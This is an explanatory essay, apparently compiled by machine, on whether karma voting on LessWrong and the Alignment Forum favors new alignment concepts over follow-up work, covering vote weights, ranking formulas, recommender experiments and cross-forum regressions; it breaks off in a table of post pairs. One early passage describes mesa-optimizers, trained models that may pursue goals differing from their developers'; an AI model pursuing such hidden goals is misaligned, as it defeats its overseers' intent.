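# Do LessWrong and Alignment Forum votes favor new alignment concepts over work that extends, tests or corrects old ones?

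## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum distribute votes and attention

LessWrong is a website where people post essays on reasoning, artificial intelligence and other subjects, and readers vote on them. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, including when the systems are more capable than people. Much alignment research appears first on these two sites, and some appears nowhere else, so votes there help determine which ideas alignment researchers read about.

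Critics of the sites object that a post that introduces a concept and gives it a good name gets more votes and discussion than one that checks whether an earlier concept holds up, and that the field produces ideas faster than it tests them. Others think this pattern is fine or doesn't exist. Both sides cite vote totals as evidence, so the voting rules matter to the disagreement. They can't settle it, but they determine what the totals mean.

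### The two sites

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and seeded it with a long run of near-daily posts on how to think, now known as the Sequences. He had been writing on a group blog since 2006 and had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization. His essays drew in people who cared about both rationality and AI, which is why, according to the team's FAQ, a site about human rationality came to carry so much writing on AI. Anyone can open an account, but moderators review newcomers' first contributions and reject some of them.

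The same team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and one account works on both. The software automatically copies every Forum post to LessWrong, with an Omega symbol next to the title, so LessWrong's general readership can vote on practically everything posted to the Forum. Anyone can read the Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. Everyone else can post alignment work on LessWrong, but it appears on the Forum only if a member or moderator promotes it.

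(The FAQ needs some care as a source. A team member, Ruby, wrote it in June 2019, and the team has patched it since without rewriting it, so a figure from January 2025 sits a few lines from a description of a home page that no longer exists.)

In 2023, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that the Alignment Forum dated from a time when basically everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, and that the field had outgrown it. They said the team might rename the Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let someone else replace it. The Forum was still running under its old name in 2025. It is unclear whether the team has dropped these ideas or just hasn't acted on them yet.

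### New framings and follow-up work

A *new framing* here means a post whose main contribution is a concept, a name or a way of seeing the problem that is new to the site. A clear example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four coauthors posted in 2019. They pointed out that training an AI system might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers trained it on. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer, and alignment researchers have used the word ever since.

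*Follow-up work* is a post whose main contribution is to extend, test or correct an idea that someone has already posted. In April 2024, for example, a group at Google DeepMind posted *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can understand. Existing ones tended to underestimate how strongly a feature was active. The group's version reduces this error by detecting whether a feature is active separately from estimating how strongly. The post is useful to people who already work with sparse autoencoders but nearly unreadable for anyone else.

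Many posts both introduce a new concept and extend, test or correct an old one. Someone who reports that an idea failed a test will often propose a replacement in the same post, and which part is the main contribution is then a matter of judgment. Neither site asks authors to say which kind of post they are writing, so anyone who wants to compare the two kinds has to sort the posts by hand.

### From submission to the front page

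Moderators review each new post and class it as spam, a personal blog post, or, if the author permits it, a front-page post. An AI classifier now makes the initial front-page decision, and staff check it. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a front-page post should be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not be about passing events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Personal blog posts can be about anything, but visitors find them only by ticking a box on the home page, browsing the archive, opening the author's profile, or noticing them in the stream of recent comments.

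Alignment posts should normally be approved whether they introduce a new concept or follow up on an old one. The published criteria don't single out corrections, though a quick correction of a week-old paper might look too much like news. One author appealed about half a dozen of these decisions, mostly successfully, but those posts were newsletters, directories and the like, not new concepts or follow-ups. Authors also worry about delay, because a post awaiting a decision is hidden from most readers for part of its first day.

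After that, the post's fate is mostly up to voters. (Moderators also pick a few posts a week to feature and email out, and once a year users go back and vote again on older posts.)

### What a vote is worth

The team asks people to upvote when they mean "I want to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less. This is not quite the same as asking whether a post is true, important or well argued, although voters may well take all of those into account.

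Each post and comment has a score, its *karma*: the sum of the upvotes minus the downvotes, with each vote counted at its weight. A user's karma is the total across everything that user has posted. A click casts an ordinary vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. The weight of both depends on the voter's own karma, on a scale that LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a reference page last updated in April 2024, sets out in full:

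| Voter's karma, from | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Two strong votes from users with 25,000 karma add 20 points, the same as ordinary votes from twenty newcomers. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but readers can see the number of votes by hovering over it.

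The team says it weights votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new sign-ups. A user commenting on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* recalled a more specific worry, that a burst of new users could swamp the site and its culture. The weights amplify the tastes of high-karma users, but the table doesn't show what those tastes are. New framings gain if these users made their names with new framings and like reading more of them, while follow-up work gains if most of them value careful checking.

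*LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a note on changes to the site, says that by default a new post starts with its author's strong upvote and a new comment with its author's ordinary upvote. A newcomer's post therefore opens at 1 point, while a post by someone with 25,000 karma opens at 10. This gives established authors a real head start in the first hour, whatever they write.

The only limit on how often a user can cast strong votes is the site's rule against mass voting. In 2018 the team said it intended to weaken the strong votes of people who use them a lot, but the 2024 table has no such discount. One user who reviewed over six weeks of their voting history reported strong-upvoting between 5 and 25 percent of posts, to signal that more people should see them, but hardly any comments. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a strong vote on a post can reflect a wish for more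 people to see it as much as a judgment of its quality.

### What a score leaves out

The discussion under that 2018 update shows how differently people vote. One commenter described voting towards a target. If two comments both deserved about 10 points and one had 18, this voter might strong-downvote that one and leave the other alone, despite thinking them equally good. Another commenter objected that a vote should express the voter's opinion of the post, not of its current total. The reply was that if everyone voted that way, the total would measure quality multiplied by readership, so a moderately good post read by a thousand people would beat an excellent one read by fifty. The objector was half persuaded.

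That reply matters for follow-up work. The Gated Sparse Autoencoders post could be the best thing anyone wrote that month and still be unable to score high, because few readers are in a position to want more of it. Target voting counteracts this by holding down the scores of widely read posts, but nobody in the thread knew how many people vote that way.

Downvotes do little to fix the problem. In the same thread, a member of the team guessed that users are two or three times as hesitant to downvote as to upvote, and admitted to not downvoting some comments that were making the site worse, because a downvote seemed too mean. If users treat posts the same way, a low score on an alignment post mostly means that few people voted, and is weak evidence that readers thought the post was bad.

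Since 2022, readers have been able to mark agreement or disagreement with a comment separately from giving it karma, so they can upvote a comment while disagreeing with it. LessWrong's FAQ describes this for comments only. A post has a single score, and the site tells readers to vote on whether they want to see more like it. That favors an upvote from a reader who finds a new concept fascinating but probably mistaken.

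### Alignment Forum karma

Posts from the Alignment Forum have two scores. The first is ordinary LessWrong karma, which anyone with an account can affect. The second, shown next to the Omega symbol, is *Alignment Forum karma*, which counts only votes from people who can vote on the Forum. When one of them votes on the LessWrong copy of a post, both scores change.

Forum karma is the sites' closest measure of specialist opinion, but it isn't independent of general readers' opinion. Forum voters see the LessWrong score next to the Forum score and read the same front page as everyone else, and their votes also count toward the LessWrong score. The two scores would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if specialists and general readers had quite different tastes. Forum members also aren't experts on every topic, so a theorist may be no better placed than an outsider to judge a paper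 on autoencoders.

### How long a post stays visible

For most of the site's life since its 2017 relaunch, karma has bought one thing above all: time near the top of the list of latest posts. The list uses the ranking formula of Hacker News, a technology site where users submit and vote on links. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) works through the code that Hacker News published. In the simplified form that *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015) gives, it is:

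rank = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^1.8

P is the item's points and T is its age in hours. Points raise an item's ranking, but because the exponent on age is well above one, age outweighs them fairly quickly.

Take an older post with 120 points and a newer one with 30. The older post drops below the newer one once

(T_old + 2) / (T_new + 2) > (119 / 29)^(1/1.8) ≈ 2.19

If the newer post is six hours old, the right-hand side is 8 × 2.19, or about 17.5, so the older post falls behind at an age of about fifteen and a half hours, despite having four times the karma. A week-old post would need roughly 7,100 points to stay level with that six-hour-old, 30-point post.

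These are Hacker News's constants, and LessWrong may well use a smaller exponent. With 1.2 in place of 1.8, the 120-point post would last about 24 hours and the week-old post would need about 1,100 points, so the week-old post would drop out of view with either exponent. The full Hacker News code also raises the points to the power 0.8, which reduces the advantage of a high score, so the 120-point post would last about 13 hours. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) tracked the top 60 stories for several days and found the formula mostly accurate, but the site had penalized a fifth of the front-page stories, including stories that drew more than 40 comments and looked controversial. LessWrong has not described any such penalty.

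The "minus one" removes the submitter's automatic vote for their own item. That vote is worth one point on Hacker News but can be worth ten or more on LessWrong. If LessWrong kept the subtraction, it cancels a newcomer's self-vote but removes only a small part of a veteran's.

What the formula does to the two kinds of post depends on how fast readers can make up their minds. A vote that arrives in the first few hours keeps a post in view, where it can collect more votes. The same vote on day five adds the same number of points to the score and does almost nothing for visibility. A reader can decide in ten minutes that a new concept is interesting. Somebody who wants to know whether a replication is sound may need an evening with the code, and by then the post has sunk. (A short, clear correction of a famous post could do perfectly well under this formula. It's slow verdicts that lose out,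 whatever the post's type.)

### The front page since 2024

In *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024), the LessWrong team complained that its own ranking formula "creates a strong incentive for discussion to always be centered around the latest content". The team also thought it very unlikely that the most important posts for a new visitor all dated from the past week or two. So it began sending users' reading and voting histories to Recombee, a commercial recommendation service, and letting it pick posts from the whole archive.

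In the first test, people clicked on the recommended posts 20 to 30 percent more often than a control group clicked on theirs, but the team found that the service was recommending the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. In what it calls a crude fix, the team rotated the recommendations and set age quotas, so that half were more than a year old, 30 percent were between a month and a year old, and 20 percent were newer. The team kept the quotas even though clicks fell.

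*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, posted later in 2024, reported that people with accounts now saw a mixed list by default, half from the old karma-and-age ranking and half from the recommender. Visitors without an account still saw only the old ranking, though the team planned to change that.

This makes attention depend less on karma, which should mostly help follow-up work, because a careful post from two years ago can now be shown to a reader whose history suggests an interest in it. But the team also found that people vote much less on old posts, possibly because voting seems to matter less by then, so a post that is read late may never get a score that reflects its readership. People also vote on clickbait-like posts at least as much as on others, so the team couldn't use votes to filter them out. The team has the voting data, so this finding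 counts fairly heavily against votes as a measure of quality, although it covers the whole site and not alignment posts in particular.

Users can also raise or lower whole topics in the karma-and-age half of the list, and the default settings boost posts tagged as rationality or "world modeling". The team added this boost when AI posts seemed about to take over the front page. It puts most alignment posts at a disadvantage against the rest of the site, perhaps some more than others. A conceptual post about how agents reason can plausibly carry a rationality tag as well as an AI tag, unlike a post on training better autoencoders. The team hasn't published how much the boost matters. Such defaults tend to stay in place because very few users ever change their settings, as the team acknowledged in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*.

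That last announcement, from May 2025, introduced a scrolling feed of posts, comments and short notes, with sliders for how much of each to show. Users could put it on their front page in place of the list of recent discussion. The feed gives comments another way to reach readers, which could matter for criticism because so much of it is posted as comments. The feed was in beta, and the team was already rewriting its algorithm. The team had also called the half-and-half list experimental, so the mix a visitor sees in late 2026 may differ from both descriptions.

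Comment order also puts corrections added to old posts at a disadvantage. In 2024, the site showed the highest-scoring comments first by default, which favors comments written while the post still had many readers. On posts from the site's early years, before it had threaded replies, the default was oldest first. A user complained that the recommender was now sending people to seventeen-year-old posts where anything learned since then sat at the bottom of the page. Another user gave "this failed to replicate" as an example of a comment that should be at the top. A member of the team agreed and thought they would try changing the order.

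## The argument that voting favors new framings, and the replies to it

One LessWrong user made the complaint in a short satirical list of imaginary posts and scores, about people hunting for a target. A post suggesting that there may be a target somewhere and that everyone should look for it gets 50 points. A post on what "target" really means gets 100, and readers thank its author for making them less confused. Someone who shoots an arrow gets 5 points and the comment "bro you missed". Someone who names the cavern where the target probably is gets 1 point. An allegory about targets and arrows gets 500. The hunter who kills the target and brings back its head gets 40 points and a polite thank-you.

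The user made up all of these numbers, so they are evidence of how the site feels to one frustrated author, not of how people vote. The user also granted that counterexamples exist and that LessWrong is better than many sites. Several commenters recognized the pattern anyway, but they gave at least four different explanations for it, and each would produce a different pattern of votes and comments.

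Also, the satire contrasts talking about a target with shooting at one, which isn't quite the contrast between new framings and follow-up work, since the first person to shoot may be doing something entirely new. People who make the complaint tend to conflate three distinctions, between new and old work, between general and specific work, and between work that is easy to read and work that is hard to read. In some of their own examples, these distinctions don't line up.

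### More people can judge a framing

The simplest explanation is that far more people want to read about alignment than work on it. One commenter compared Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" with the original post on latent adversarial training. People outside the field can follow Yudkowsky's post, which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The other post proposes training AI systems to behave well even when something disturbs their internal activity, not just their inputs. The commenter had once thought this post might have the fewest votes relative to its promise.

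Suppose, for example, that 2,000 readers are able to judge a new framing and 5 percent of them upvote it, giving it 100 votes. Only 150 readers are able to judge a technical extension of an older idea, and 20 percent of them upvote it, giving it 30. The extension's score is less than a third of the framing's, even though readers able to judge it were four times as likely to upvote it.

If every vote counts for one point, a post's score is N × p, where N is the number of readers who can judge it and p is the share of them who upvote it. The framing's N is about 13 times as large as the extension's, so the extension needs a p about 13 times as high to tie, or upvotes from 67 percent of its readers. Even if all 150 upvoted it, it would score lower than any framing upvoted by more than 7.5 percent of the 2,000. The framing has this advantage even though nobody in the example votes carelessly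 or prefers new ideas to old ones.

Approval per reader isn't obviously the better measure, though. The 150 people who open a dense technical post have mostly chosen it because they already like the topic, so their 20 percent isn't directly comparable with the framing post's 5 percent. And a post that helps 100 people a little may do more good than one that helps 30 people a little. But the sum doesn't measure how much a post helps each person. A researcher who changes a year's plans because of a post can add at most one strong vote. A staff member at the Effective Altruism Forum, a site with a similar karma system for people trying to do the most good they can, made this point about niche posts there. The staff member was fine with such posts scoring low as long as everyone who needed them saw them, but thought they often left the front page too soon for that.

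If audience size fully explains the votes, newness itself shouldn't matter. A correction that anyone can follow should do as well as an equally accessible new framing, and a new idea that few people can follow should do badly. The complainers' own examples fit this fairly well. Latent adversarial training was a new idea when readers neglected it. Infra-Bayesianism, which another commenter said gets too little discussion, is also a new framework, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when it may have no exactly correct model of the world. Two examples chosen by people with a grievance aren't much evidence, but they count against a simple preference for novelty.

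Follow-up work starts at a disadvantage because readers have to know the earlier idea first. eukaryote, in *writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes* (2025), described a similar disadvantage in blogging generally. Someone who quickly writes a post about an unfamiliar subject writes at the level of most readers, while an expert often needs several paragraphs of background before the point makes sense. One LessWrong author's scores fit this pattern. Two posts that took about a month of full-time work got 71 and 36 karma, while three that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The author attributed this to month-long projects filling up with technical details that aren't fun to read.

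It is less clear how much of this an author can fix. A commenter under eukaryote's post got 57 karma for a technical correction about what "genetic fitness" means, which had taken a lot of work, but got 241, 295 and 336 for three other laborious posts. The commenter had written those three for LessWrong's readers, and admitted that the correction's main claim had been a bit muddled. Another commenter reported that their most researched posts were also their most popular. These are only a few self-reports, but they suggest that the size of a post's audience depends on the writing as well as the topic.

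### Whether vote weights make up for it

One reply to the audience argument is that LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. If the people who can judge technical work have a lot of karma, their heavier votes could offset their small numbers. In the invented example, the extension's 30 voters would each need to add about 3.3 times as many points, on average, as the framing's 100 voters for the two posts to score equally.

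Ordinary votes are worth 1 or 2 points, so without strong votes the extension would get at most 60 points against the framing's 100. Strong votes can put it ahead. Suppose all 30 of its voters have between 10,000 and 25,000 karma, and six of them cast strong votes worth 9 points each. The extension then gets 24 × 2 + 6 × 9 = 102 points. But this assumes that the framing's voters all have less than 1,000 karma and cast ordinary votes. If 20 of them have at least 1,000 karma, the framing gets 120 points, and the extension needs nine strong votes to beat it.

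Alignment Forum karma should correct more for audience size, because it leaves out most of the general audience. Suppose 300 of the people who can judge the framing have Forum votes, and so do 100 of those who can judge the extension. At the same approval rates of 5% and 20%, the framing gets 15 votes and the extension gets 20, so the extension comes out ahead. If audience size is the main cause, framings should have a smaller lead in Forum karma than in LessWrong karma. If specialists hold specific claims to a higher standard, or admire framings more, much of that lead should remain.

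Forum members don't always understand what they are voting on, either. One alignment researcher corrected a well-received post that depended on a point about reinforcement learning, and gave a 98 percent chance that most of its upvoters had not understood that point. The researcher cited the post's Forum karma because it seemed unfair to expect general readers to spot the problem. Someone replied that a moderator had probably promoted the post to the Forum, and that voters may have taken the promotion as a sign of quality.

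### Specific claims can be wrong

The satire's author explained it differently, saying that readers hold anyone who tries to do something concrete to a much higher standard. This is clearly at least partly right. The claim that the target is in a particular cavern can be false, but it's hard to see how anyone could refute the suggestion that people should think more carefully about the word "target". A reader who finds a flaw in an experiment has a reason to withhold an upvote and something to write in the comments.

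If high standards are the main cause, follow-up work should draw more downvotes and critical comments per reader, including from readers who understand it. A small audience alone would produce few votes but no hostility. Concrete work that succeeds should do fine, because it meets the standard. But in the satire's last line, the hunter with the head gets 40 points although nobody finds fault with anything, so high standards can't explain that low score.

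One commenter disputed the premise, saying that readers often receive concrete empirical safety research well. Popular posts may also get more scrutiny. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* (2026), the user TurnTrout asked the site to put scores below comments instead of above them. One person replied that a high score makes them more eager to look for a serious flaw, since finding one there earns more status and karma than finding it somewhere obscure. By that reasoning, correcting a famous framing is one of the better-rewarded things to write. Another person said they put more effort into correcting popular posts because those mislead more people. Another author, whose inconclusive literature reviews usually get 40 to 70 karma, reported that the exceptions were the times they made a big claim and then retracted it, which did very well.

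However, scrutiny doesn't reliably keep a post's score down. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, rohinmshah warned that any given high-karma post has a real chance of containing significant reasoning problems, and listed examples from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Another user then sampled 20 posts at random and guessed that the chance was about 30 percent, with a range from 10 to 50. To show that voters apply a double standard, someone would also need to know the error rate among low-scoring technical posts, which could easily be as high.

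### Dense posts draw silence

The commenter who brought up infra-Bayesianism described something different. They enjoy and upvote the posts but don't comment, because they don't feel competent to add anything useful. Other readers presumably feel the same, and an empty comment section makes them even less willing to comment first.

This would mostly affect comments. An affected post should have few comments for its number of votes, and those comments should be friendly. High standards would produce nearly the opposite, so reading the comments should usually be enough to tell the two apart. Affected posts also lose some readers, because people find posts through the stream of recent comments.

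If the problem is that readers don't respond, giving them something easy to do may help. One group of alignment researchers described their problem in a post and asked readers to predict the answers to a set of concrete questions, then published the results in a second post. A commenter recalled that this got quite good engagement but added that the research was also unusually impressive, so it is hard to know how much the format contributed.

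### Framing has more status

A fourth explanation is about authors. One commenter argued that, outside LessWrong, coming up with a frame has more status than filling in somebody else's, so independent thinkers tend towards framing. Another said it is much easier to show the kind of intelligence LessWrong values by writing a philosophical treatise than by accomplishing something.

The first of these could be true even if LessWrong had no votes at all. If the ablest writers prefer to write framings, framings will outscore follow-ups partly because they are better posts, and the gap should shrink when one compares posts by the same author. If instead it's the voters who admire framings more, the gap should remain even between posts by one author that are equally readable. None of the other three explanations would produce a gap there, unless one post also made a more specific claim than the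 other. (The commenter who raised status was thinking of areas like self-tracking and forecasting research, not alignment, and said that other considerations could swamp the effect.)

### Whether alignment needs framings more

A commenter answered that remark about status with the most direct defense of the alleged bias, suggesting that independent thinkers may look for new frames because the existing ones aren't good enough. People often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet agree on what the problems are or what would count as solving them. The commenter argued that filling in the details of a bad frame is mostly wasted work, and so was more sympathetic to another post proposing a frame than to another filling in the details of an existing one, but expected the second kind to become more useful as people understand AI better.

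This is a decent argument against extending old ideas, but a much weaker one against testing and correcting them. A field with no agreed foundations needs to get rid of bad frames as well as think of new ones. In the same discussion, one researcher argued that funders should favor insightful critiques as much as constructive ideas. When there are a huge number of possible approaches and nobody is making much progress, ruling out half of them is worth at least as much as proposing one more.

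In the same discussion, the first researcher and another disagreed about how much follow-up work newcomers should do, though both take the lack of foundations seriously. The other researcher regretted having spent too long looking for novel ideas while still misunderstanding what makes alignment hard, and wanted newcomers to build on existing theory until they understood its constraints. The first researcher objected that most of that theory is unnecessary, and that exactly how one engages with earlier work is less important than constantly asking why a question matters.

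### Survivorship bias

Another reply came from a commenter who agreed that LessWrong should reward concrete work more but thought the satire suffered from survivorship bias. The commenter said that many posts about the nature of the target get almost no karma and are forgotten, while decent shots at the target get closer to 50 karma than 5, even when nobody comments.

Suppose authors post 100 framings and 100 follow-ups. Five of the framings get 300 points each and the other 95 get 10 each, while every follow-up gets 50. The average framing then gets 24.5 points, about half as many as the average follow-up. But the five highest-scoring posts are all framings, so anyone who goes by memory or by the list of top posts will conclude that voters favor framings.

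A similar distortion occurred on the Effective Altruism Forum. All ten of its highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Two staff members who reported this worried that people were using the list of top posts to judge what the community cared about.

The complaint could still be true even if many failed framings have been forgotten. Readers forget a failed replication with 3 points as easily as a failed framing with 3 points, and the commenter's figure of 50 points for a decent attempt is an impression, like the satire's 5. It's quite possible that framings have both a higher average score and more famous successes. Checking would require a sample of posts, sorted by kind, that includes the ones nobody remembers.

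### Harms's critique of karma

*Improving on the Karma System* (2021), by Max Harms (Raelifin), lists ten problems with karma. None is specifically about new framings, but several would tend to favor them: popularity isn't the same as quality, a score's meaning depends on how many people read the post, and karma rewards quick reactions. Someone who skims each post for two minutes before voting can vote on 30 posts in the hour a careful reader spends on one, so the skimmer has far more influence on the scores, even if every post stays on the front page forever.

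Harms proposed replacing the single vote with a button to thank the author and a separate rating of the post's quality, from half a star to five stars. The site would show a weighted average of the ratings instead of a sum, so a post with an audience of 150 would no longer be at a disadvantage. Moderators would review a sample of posts and publish their reasons. The site would then treat each earlier rating as a bet on the moderators' judgment, so readers whose ratings were close would gain weight and the others would lose it. A commenter pointed out that people would exaggerate their ratings to pull the average towards their own view, and Harms switched to a weighted median, which removes most of the reason to exaggerate.

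It isn't clear that this would favor follow-up work. The suggested guidelines gave up to one star for each of five qualities. One was correctness, but another was interestingness, which Harms described as pointing in novel and useful directions. A lot would depend on what the moderators liked.

The objections were mostly practical. A moderator said the team would probably try several voting systems on the comments of a few posts, but not five-star ratings, because many users habitually give everything the top rating. Some people wanted to keep the current system, saying that karma does a modest job of pointing readers to popular posts and that a more complicated system would distract from the writing. Someone noted that the current system needs only addition and subtraction, while the proposed one involved normal distributions and integrals. Another commenter worried about Goodhart's law,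 the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, and thought karma still worked because nobody paid it much attention. Defenders of the proposal answered that karma misleads even when everybody votes honestly.

Harms had also complained that an egalitarian system gives good judges no more influence than bad ones. A commenter asked whether Harms knew that LessWrong weights its votes. Harms said yes and conceded that the post should have mentioned it. But an author on LessWrong gains heavier votes by writing popular framings, while under the proposal that author would have to be good at judging other people's posts.

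In a 2026 post, TurnTrout cited Harms but proposed much smaller changes, including hiding a comment's score for its first hour. This might reduce herding, but the 2,000 would still outvote the 150. habryka, who helped rebuild the site in 2017, replied under *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that people need some measure of quality before they decide whether to read something, and estimated reading perhaps 10 percent of what they scroll past. TurnTrout partly agreed and suggested leaving karma at the top of a comment while moving the voting buttons and the agreement score to the bottom.

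## What the sites' own voting data show

The data for checking the complaint are public. In May 2026 someone downloaded practically all of LessWrong through the site's public interface and posted the result online. The dataset contains 45,933 posts, the most recent from May 6, and 906,338 comments. It includes each post's full text, author, date, length, score and number of votes. It also includes the curation date for the 738 posts (1.6 percent) that moderators had curated, or chosen to feature and email to subscribers.

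Most of these posts get little discussion. A quarter have no comments and the median post has 4, though a few very large discussions raise the average to about 20. About half of the posts reached the front page, and 4 percent have a score below zero.

The crawl doesn't include topic tags or Alignment Forum karma, so anyone who wants only the alignment posts has to identify them from the text or fetch the tags separately. It doesn't separate upvotes from downvotes, so a post with 10 points from 20 votes could have received five ordinary downvotes or a single strong one. It has each post's score as of May 2026 but no earlier scores. It also leaves out posts that moderators hadn't approved and the short notes that users post outside the normal list.

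Nobody appears to have published a study, with this crawl or any other data, comparing the karma of alignment posts that offer new framings with that of follow-up work. The academic work on the community provides relevant background but doesn't count votes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks and shared jargon that give the community influence but may also narrow its thinking.

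In an early thread, a LessWrong user complained that the site had an unspoken contempt for novel work and that people endlessly conjectured about biases without discussing how to test their conjectures. When someone asked how to test these claims, the user suggested marking discussion threads as novel or not, and as conjecture or an attempt at testing, then comparing the karma of the categories. That is roughly the right comparison, but nobody in the thread posted any counts.

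This proposal usefully treats novelty and testing as separate questions, so it can accommodate a post that both introduces an idea and tests it. The user's complaint about novelty is also still useful because it was the opposite of today's complaint, which is a reason not to trust anyone's impression of what the site likes.

### Posts shared between two forums

The nearest thing to a statistical study asks a different question. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, took 189 posts that authors had shared between the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and LessWrong from March to September 2025. Kniejski sorted them into six categories and estimated how many LessWrong points went with each EA Forum point:

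| Kind of post | Posts | LessWrong points per 100 EA Forum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| Choosing between causes | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, such as animal welfare | 11 | 35 |

The categories in the AI safety rows don't separate speculation from solid work, so those rows can't show whether voters prefer one to the other. "Practical" meant advice, job openings and calls for applications. "Factual" meant news, such as an explanation of a new California AI law. "Hypothetical" meant everything else about AI safety, so it would include both new framings and failed replications. One of Kniejski's examples of a hypothetical post is follow-up work, a long critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

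Even with better categories, a ratio between two forums can't reveal a preference that both share. Suppose EA Forum readers give the typical follow-up 30 points and the typical new framing 90, while LessWrong readers give them 45 and 135. Both forums favor new framings three to one, but the ratio between the forums is 1.5 for each kind of post, so the regression would find no difference between the two kinds. Kniejski used EA Forum karma as a proxy for a post's quality, which is reasonable only if that karma isn't itself biased toward new framings.

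The estimates are also fragile. The model has no constant term, and each post belongs to one category, so the estimate for a category is

b = Σxy / Σx²

where x is a post's EA Forum karma and y its LessWrong karma. Squaring x gives the most popular posts nearly all the influence. One announcement of a new YouTube channel had 243 points on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong, and it counts for as much in the denominator as 66 posts with 30 points each. Kniejski pointed out this post, and warned that outliers seemed to have a strong effect on the results. (The model accounts for 59 percent of the variance in LessWrong karma, but a model without a constant measures variance from zero instead of from the average, which flatters it. Kniejski warned about that too.)

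The regression is decent evidence that LessWrong readers like general discussion of AI risk more than EA Forum readers do, relative to job openings and news. It provides almost no evidence about whether they favor new framings.

### Evidence from the Effective Altruism Forum

The EA Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong, and people there have studied more closely what its karma measures. Two staff members reported that all ten of the forum's top posts of 2022 were about the community. They explained that nearly every reader has opinions about the community and feels able to vote on posts about it. They imagined an author who writes about a problem with randomized trials and gets a few questions, then quickly writes a post about the site's font and gets a lot of karma.

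This is a measured case of the audience effect, at least at the top of the list, but the popular topic was the community, not new ideas. A post about the community can introduce a new concept or continue an existing argument, such as one about a building purchase.

Some readers of that post saw no problem. One argued that high karma usefully marks posts that a general reader will get something out of, and that it rarely elevates bad posts, though it often misses good ones. Another reader pointed out that a score doesn't show how divided the voters were. If every vote has the same weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same total as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, though the second may have pleased everyone it was meant for.

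One user checked 20 high-karma EA Forum posts and estimated that about 30 percent of such posts have significant reasoning problems, which conflicts with the claim that karma rarely elevates bad posts. Sampling error alone gives a 90 percent interval of roughly 16 to 48 percent, almost as wide as the user's own range of 10 to 50 percent, so that range barely allows for mistakes in the user's judgment of what counts as a reasoning problem. The check also didn't separate framings from follow-ups, so it can't show whether voters overlook more errors in one kind than in the other.

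Flawed posts may score well because voters miss the flaws, rather than because they see them and don't care. rohinmshah, who had raised the problem, noticed that a post's karma sometimes started to fall after a comment explained what was wrong with it. But rohinmshah hadn't tracked this carefully, and critics probably remember mostly the cases where their criticism worked.

The person who ran the 20-post check also reported that the average EA Forum post had 1,235 words, while posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600. If LessWrong is similar, any comparison of framings with follow-ups has to account for post length.

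### Karma inflation

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. When the EA Forum introduced strong votes and heavier votes for some users in late 2018, it apparently never reweighted the old votes. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on that forum, complained of substantial inflation as a result, which makes recent posts look better than old ones. LessWrong has the same problem. A commenter on *History of LessWrong*, a set of graphs of activity on the site, attributed a shift in the numbers mostly to changes in self-upvoting and the growing weight of the average vote. The commenter suggested using the number of votes instead of the score, which removes the weights but counts downvotes the same as upvotes.

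One analyst of the EA Forum divided each post's karma by the average for the month it appeared, which moved a 2014 post to the top of the all-time list. Commenters found two flaws. First, a month's average doesn't adjust for votes that arrive later. One author said that their 2015 post had stayed at around 10 points for most of its life before gradually rising to 59 as people kept linking to it. That post ranked second for its year. Second, the spread of scores may have changed, so a score of twice the average could be rarer in some years than in others.

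LessWrong posts keep receiving votes too. "Reward is not the optimization target", a 2022 essay by TurnTrout, had 341 points in December 2023, 378 in an older copy of LessWrong's "Reward Functions" topic page, and 400 by September 2026. Scores can also fall, as with "Simulators", an influential post on language models, which went from 612 to 606.

Score inflation favors follow-up work because it is published later, but the original has had longer to collect late votes. Neither effect matters much when the posts are a few months apart, but over three years they could change which post has the higher score.

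### Introducing posts and their follow-ups

Here are some well-known pairs. The scores for the sharp left turn, shard theory and "List of Lethalities" pairs are from December 2023, and the rest are from late 2025 or 2026.

| Introducing or earlier post | Points | Follow-up | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural abstraction: project introduction (2021) | 168 | Same author's project update (2021) | 88 |
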